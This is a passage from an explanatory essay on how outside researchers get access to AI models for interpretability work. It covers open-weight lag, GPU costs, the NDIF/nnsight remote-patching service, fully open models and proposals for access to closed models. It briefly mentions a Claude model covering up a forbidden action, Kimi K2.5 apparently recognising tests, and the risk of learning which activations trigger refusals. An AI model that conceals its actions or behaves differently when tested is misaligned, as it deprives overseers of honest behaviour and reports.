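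Defenders of the releases can fairly call them a subsidy. Google paid to train Gemma Scope and gave it away, and researchers were free to criticise it. Google would not have published the weights if it had wanted to protect its method from scrutiny, and two of Gemma Scope's makers helped with one of the critical studies.

When labs release models and dictionaries, they influence what academics study, even if they attach no conditions. Outside critics have also relied on these releases, concentrating their tests on Gemma 2 and on dictionaries. Groups that might have worked on a different method spent 2025 testing dictionaries. Their tests were useful because they helped persuade DeepMind's team to change direction, but they addressed a question that the companies had raised.

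There is some evidence that companies influence academic research deliberately, mostly in the open. DeepMind's team tried to persuade other researchers to change their approach, both in its pivot post and in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). Company researchers also supervise people at the start of their careers. The pivot post describes several projects that the team supervised in the MATS training programme, including studies of what a model learns when it is trained to reason and how models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. Supervisors affect what their students work on, and some of the most sought-after supervisors in this field work for a few companies. Their students go on to jobs across the field. Supervision could therefore be a stronger influence than any released dictionary, but no one has traced where these students go or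 what they study afterwards.

Labs may also influence academic research through the price of using their models. OpenAI has a programme that gives researchers credits towards using its models, and one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said that experiments through its service get expensive without them. No interviewee complained that a company had refused credits because it disliked the topic. But the interviews covered only 12 people in 2023, and someone whose work depends on a company's goodwill might not mention such a refusal.

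In the pivot post, DeepMind's team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google and says it has a lot of freedom to pursue what it considers important. The denial is weak evidence by itself because it comes from employees talking about their employer. But it fits the rest of the record reasonably well, since people with no connection to Google had recommended much the same approach earlier.

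Companies' decisions about what to withhold have been more obviously deliberate. OpenAI cited safety and competition as reasons for saying little about GPT-4, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet. Neither mentioned wanting to direct academic research, but withholding information has that effect. A researcher who wants to know how a frontier model comes to conceal information has to study a weaker open model, join a company, or choose another question.

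Researchers can use a downloaded model without asking permission, but companies could steer research much more directly if they granted access to closed models one project at a time. Bucknall and Trager favour giving trusted researchers deeper access for sufficiently relevant projects, and they suggest that a board independent of the company's own research decide which projects qualify.

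## Larger open models and outside access to closed ones

Researchers can study a model close to the frontier without a company's permission, because several developers publish the weights of very large models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. On Epoch's capability index, that gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

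The lag is longer on some tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page estimated it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The undated analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks but eight to ten months on eight private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not. Counting models that companies keep for internal use would widen the gap further.

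Many of these open models are far larger than the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters. In late October 2026, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion.

For many questions, computing power and engineering are now bigger obstacles than secrecy. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model used in each. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on the MMLU benchmark, where guessing gives 25%, although much stronger open models were available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute this at least partly to infrastructure, but they had some reason to favour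 that explanation because they had built a service to solve the problem. Researchers also had years of results on the older models to build on.

### The memory arithmetic

Developers commonly store a model's weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. The table shows how many 80 GB graphics processors, such as Nvidia's H100, it takes to hold the weights at that size, based on the rounded parameter counts in the models' names.

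| Parameters | Example | Weights at 16 bits | 80 GB processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Gemma 2 2B | 4 GB | 1 |
| 27 billion | Gemma 3 27B | 54 GB | 1 |
| 405 billion | Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 11 |
| 1 trillion | Mistral Large 4 | 2,000 GB | 25 |

These are minimums, because the processors also need memory for activations. Attribution patching needs more of it, since the backward pass uses intermediate values from every layer. With eight processors to a server, Llama 3.1 405B takes up two servers and Mistral Large 4 takes up four. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say experiments become much harder at about 70 billion parameters. Beyond that, researchers have to split the model across machines and adapt their experiment to the split.

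Storing each parameter in 4 bits would shrink a trillion-parameter model to 500 GB, which fits on one server. But rounding the weights changes the activations slightly, so a careful researcher would check any finding on the original model.

Mistral Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Each token therefore takes about an eighth as much arithmetic as it does in Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. This doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use a different 49 billion.

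Dictionaries add far more. The next table assumes 4 billion tokens of text, 16-bit activations, and 16 features per residual stream dimension. It also assumes that each processor sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a reasonable rate for an H100.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 26 layers, 2,304 dimensions | 126 layers, 16,384 dimensions |
| Storing one layer's activations | 18 TB | 131 TB |
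| Running the model on the text | 14 GPU-hours | 2,250 GPU-hours |
| Training one dictionary | 3 GPU-hours | 143 GPU-hours |
| Training one for every layer | 74 GPU-hours | 18,000 GPU-hours |
| Weights in the full set | 4.4 billion | 1.1 trillion |

A university group with 16 H100s would need about seven weeks to run Llama 3.1 405B on the text and train the full set, assuming no failures and enough storage for 16.5 petabytes of activations. Patching an activation on a few hundred prompts takes only minutes once the model is loaded. Methods that need few passes through the model, such as patching, probes and the Jacobian lens, are therefore more practical for large models.

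Studying larger models can be worth the expense. Researchers found signs that Kimi K2.5, a model with 1 trillion parameters, recognised when it was being tested, but did not find the same signs in smaller models.

### Experiments on a shared copy

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open-weight models loaded and lets many researchers experiment on the same copy, so a researcher who patches one model for an hour a week doesn't need to own four servers. According to NDIF, the US National Science Foundation funds the project, Northeastern University develops it, and a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois provides the hardware.

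Researchers use it through nnsight, a free software library. A request goes through four steps:

1. The researcher writes the experiment in ordinary PyTorch, the usual programming framework for neural networks. Instead of running the code, nnsight records it as an intervention graph, a list of operations and the points where they connect to the model.
2. nnsight sends the graph and the prompts to NDIF. The model's weights stay where they are.
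3. NDIF inserts the operations into the model's forward pass. If the model is spread over many processors, each one receives the whole graph and applies it to its own share of the parameters.
4. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one MLP to 10 at the last token, which changes the model's output from "truth" to "lie". The intervention takes three lines of code. Adding `remote=True` to one of them runs the experiment on NDIF instead of the researcher's own machine, so a student can debug it on a small model and then try it on a large one.

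The graph can read a value at one point in the model and use it to change another, as long as the change doesn't come earlier in the same pass. For example, a researcher can't use the output of layer 20 to change layer 10. Patching meets this condition, and nnsight can also compute gradients, so NDIF supports every step that circuit research requires.

Doing the arithmetic on the server saves a lot of data transfer. For a 1,000-token prompt, the residual stream at all 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B comes to about 4.1 GB, which would take more than a minute to send at 60 MB per second. A patching study needs only the logit difference, which is a single number. Petals, an earlier system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, has to send activations to the researcher's machine and back for every intervention. In a direct comparison, NDIF was much faster than Petals. It was also faster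 than running the model on a dedicated research server once the model had about 3 billion parameters. The test prompts came from the indirect-object task, which is best known from research on GPT-2 small.

NDIF's *Get Started* page offers free access to several sizes of Llama 3.1 and to DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also shows OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and says researchers can have other models, including training checkpoints, loaded on demand. All the language models named on these pages came out in 2025 or earlier, so a researcher who wants one from late 2026 would have to request it or host it elsewhere.

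NDIF has other limits. NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded hardware to people with a US affiliation or collaborator, though anyone can use nnsight on their own machines. The service is designed for jobs that may last a fraction of a second, so it seems poorly suited to recording billions of activations for a dictionary. It also hosts only models whose weights are already public, so it can spare a researcher the cost of running Llama 3.1 405B but can't provide access to Claude.

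### What public training data add

A researcher with the weights of a trillion-parameter model can find out what it computes on a prompt, but often not why it learned to do so. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it checked included the recipe for its training data. Hanna and colleagues had the same problem when they asked whether GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit was general or memorised.

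Suppose a model correctly answers that 1,732 × 17 is 29,444. A researcher who has the training text can search it for "29,444" near the two factors. If the calculation appears 50 times, the model may have memorised it. If it never appears, the model probably worked the answer out, and its circuit is worth studying as arithmetic. The researcher can also choose a hundred products that appear in the text and a hundred that don't, and patch the same components on both sets. The search has to allow for different ways of writing the calculation, so even a complete dataset doesn't give a perfect answer.

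Checkpoints and training code allow stronger tests than patching, because researchers can intervene on the cause of a mechanism and not only on the finished mechanism. If a behaviour appears between two checkpoints, they can look at the text used to train the model in between, remove the suspected passages and repeat that part of training. EleutherAI did something similar when it changed the pronouns in the last part of Pythia's training data.

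Pythia has become dated, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, has tried to replace it. Ai2's Olmo family had already given researchers a second set of fully open models. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that share one architecture and training recipe. The release includes checkpoints from throughout training, code, logs, evaluation results and some shorter experiments on architecture. Researchers can continue training from a checkpoint with a different recipe, or compare two designs under matched conditions. They could use such a comparison to test whether Qwen's compact circuits come from its type of attention.

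The Olmicro models are hybrids, meaning they combine attention with another kind of layer. That makes them more like some recent models than Pythia is, but circuit methods built around attention heads may need adapting to cover the other layers. Olmicro was the first of four releases planned for that week, along with agents for research and web browsing and a model that handles images as well as text.

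Ai2 lists several discoveries that outsiders have made with its open releases, including unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of a model's reasoning and the reuse of human-written text. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its releases, but the list does include questions that researchers can't answer with weights alone. The main drawback of these models is that they are small. Mistral Large 4 has about 370 times as many parameters as the largest Olmicro model, so researchers often have to choose between a model whose history is known and one that shows the behaviour they want to study.

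### Three ways into a closed model

Some questions, such as why Claude covered up a forbidden action, are about a particular closed model and can't be answered by studying an open one. There are three main ways to let outsiders study such a model's activations.

The first is a research interface. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could run NDIF's software on their own models, and *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this an American standard. A researcher's code would run inside the company's system, next to the weights but unable to copy them, while the company monitored its use and limited downloads. Bau directs NDIF and McGrath works at Goodfire, so both would benefit from such a standard. Their main complaint was still easy to check: in early 2025, researchers studying how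 models reason at length had turned to China's DeepSeek-R1 because OpenAI offered no access to the internals of its own reasoning models.

Anthropic has long had a similar internal system, Garçon, which lets employees inspect and change models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs whatever code the user writes, so each user needs a separate copy of the model for safety. NDIF accepts only intervention graphs, so unrelated users can share one copy. An interface for outsiders would need a similar restriction.

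The second option is a secure room, either physical or digital. In a physical one, the researcher works on the company's premises under supervision. The digital version is a secure enclave, protected hardware that runs the researcher's analysis without exposing the model to the researcher or the researcher's data to the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) discusses both, and notes that enclaves require all parties to be online at once and still need to become more efficient on very large computations.

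The third approach is to bring outside researchers into the company for a limited time, with accounts that expire and access only to what their project requires. The Anthropic Fellows programme comes closest to this, and fellows have contributed to research on Claude's activations. But Anthropic supervises their projects, so the programme gives outsiders access but little independence.

### The companies' concerns

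The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts, some from AI companies, about the risks of letting outsiders examine closed models. Google supported the project. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) groups the risks into seven kinds: stolen models, reconstructed capabilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental leaks, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended.

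Charnock and colleagues add staff time, which may matter as much in practice. Someone has to negotiate the terms, set up the safeguards and answer questions, and the people who know how are usually busy with the next model. The main concerns apply to circuit research in different ways:

| Concern | How circuit research could raise it | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | A user downloads them piece by piece | Keep weights inside the company's system, cap downloads, monitor use |
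| Leaked design secrets | The length of an activation vector reveals the model's width | Confidentiality agreements, access only to what the project needs |
| Bypassed safeguards | A user learns which activations trigger a refusal | Screening, records of every operation |
| Tampering | A user changes the model's activations or weights | Discard every change at the end of the run |
| Staff time | Each project needs its own agreement and support | Standard terms, one person to coordinate |

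A cap on downloads works well against theft of the weights. If a company limited each researcher to 100 MB a day, copying a 2,000 GB model would take about 55 years. A patching study that returned a million logit differences would need only about 4 MB.

Design secrets are harder to protect because some contain very little information. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier research that worked out details of closed models' architecture from log-probabilities alone. They also warn that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. This could be a particular problem with academics, since many of their students later take jobs at competing companies and download limits can't stop them from using what they remember.

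Charnock and colleagues conclude that safeguards from other industries can probably handle these risks, which seems plausible for theft and tampering. However, banks usually admit auditors because the law requires it, whereas an AI company that admits a circuit researcher mostly takes on extra work and risks a paper that embarrasses it.

### What companies have granted so far

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does put some pressure on companies. Those that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components where appropriate. Neither "sufficient" nor "appropriate" has an agreed meaning. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels:

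- Black-box access, with minimal information about the model.
- Grey-box access, which adds some internals, such as log-probabilities or selected activations, and substantial information.
- White-box access, with activations, gradients, fine-tuning and comprehensive information.

They match the levels to the Code's terms, with white-box access corresponding to the most demanding one, "more innovative" processes. Hurel and colleagues use the same levels but separate reading a model's internals from changing them. They allow some reading of activations at the middle level and put full write access at the top, together with the complete weights and training data. This grouping is unhelpful for circuit research, which needs to change activations but doesn't need a copy of the weights. An interface like NDIF's would let researchers change activations without giving them the weights.

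The Code also concerns evaluators who test for serious risks. It gives no right of access to a professor who wants to know whether Claude uses the same steps as Pythia to pick out a name.

Evaluators have received much less than the top level of access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that evaluators were often restricted to black-box access and had days rather than weeks for testing. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Conditions had improved in some evaluations, where companies let evaluators read the model's written reasoning or gave them more time.

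Commenters on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, described two later cases. They said OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards to test before release, but Apollo did not have access to a version of Anthropic's Fable without its restrictions on AI research. Removing safeguards changes what a model will say, and neither case involved activations. The record may be incomplete, because a METR employee in the discussion indicated that evaluators' agreements with the companies partly determine what they can disclose.

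The post is mainly about outsiders using the best models to speed up their own work. One commenter distinguishes this from studying the models, which requires other kinds of access, such as fine-tuning and interfaces to their internals. A company could therefore give every academic generous access to its best assistant without advancing circuit research. As of December 2026, no frontier company appears to offer outside academics a service for patching its best model's activations.

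### What each option allows, and who controls it

| Option | What a researcher can test | What stays out of reach | On whom the researcher depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large open-weight model on own or rented hardware | Circuits and features in a model some months behind the frontier | Usually, the training text behind them | Whoever pays for the hardware |
| NDIF | The same, on the models it hosts | Very long jobs, most likely | A government funder and two universities |
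| Fully open model | Also when a mechanism formed, and from what text | Behaviours that appear only in larger models | The non-profit that trains the next one |
| Interface to a closed model | Circuits and features in that model | Training data, and anything the company blocks | The company, which can end access |
| Secure room | Potentially weights and training records too | Work that needs months or free exchange of data | The company and its supervisors |
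| Temporary place inside the company | Much of what employees can test | Projects the company declines | The company, which may also review publications |

Researchers are most independent when they hold a copy of the weights. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, and another group can repeat the experiment years later, as people still do with GPT-2 small. The company behind a closed model may retire the version that a paper describes. Charnock and colleagues therefore stress continued access to the same version so that others can check the results.

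People who download models depend on companies to keep releasing them. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. A few companies could widen the gap between open and closed models by withholding the weights of their next models, as OpenAI did after GPT-2.

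A very limited interface might be enough to address one of the field's main unanswered questions, whether circuits found in open models also exist in closed ones. Researchers would submit pairs of prompts, such as the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum sentences. The company would patch the early, middle and late parts of its model in turn and return three logit differences per pair, without revealing the number of layers, their width or any activations. Outsiders could run the same test on Mistral Large 4 and compare the results. The comparison could show that the two models process the landmark at very different depths, though three numbers can't identify a circuit.
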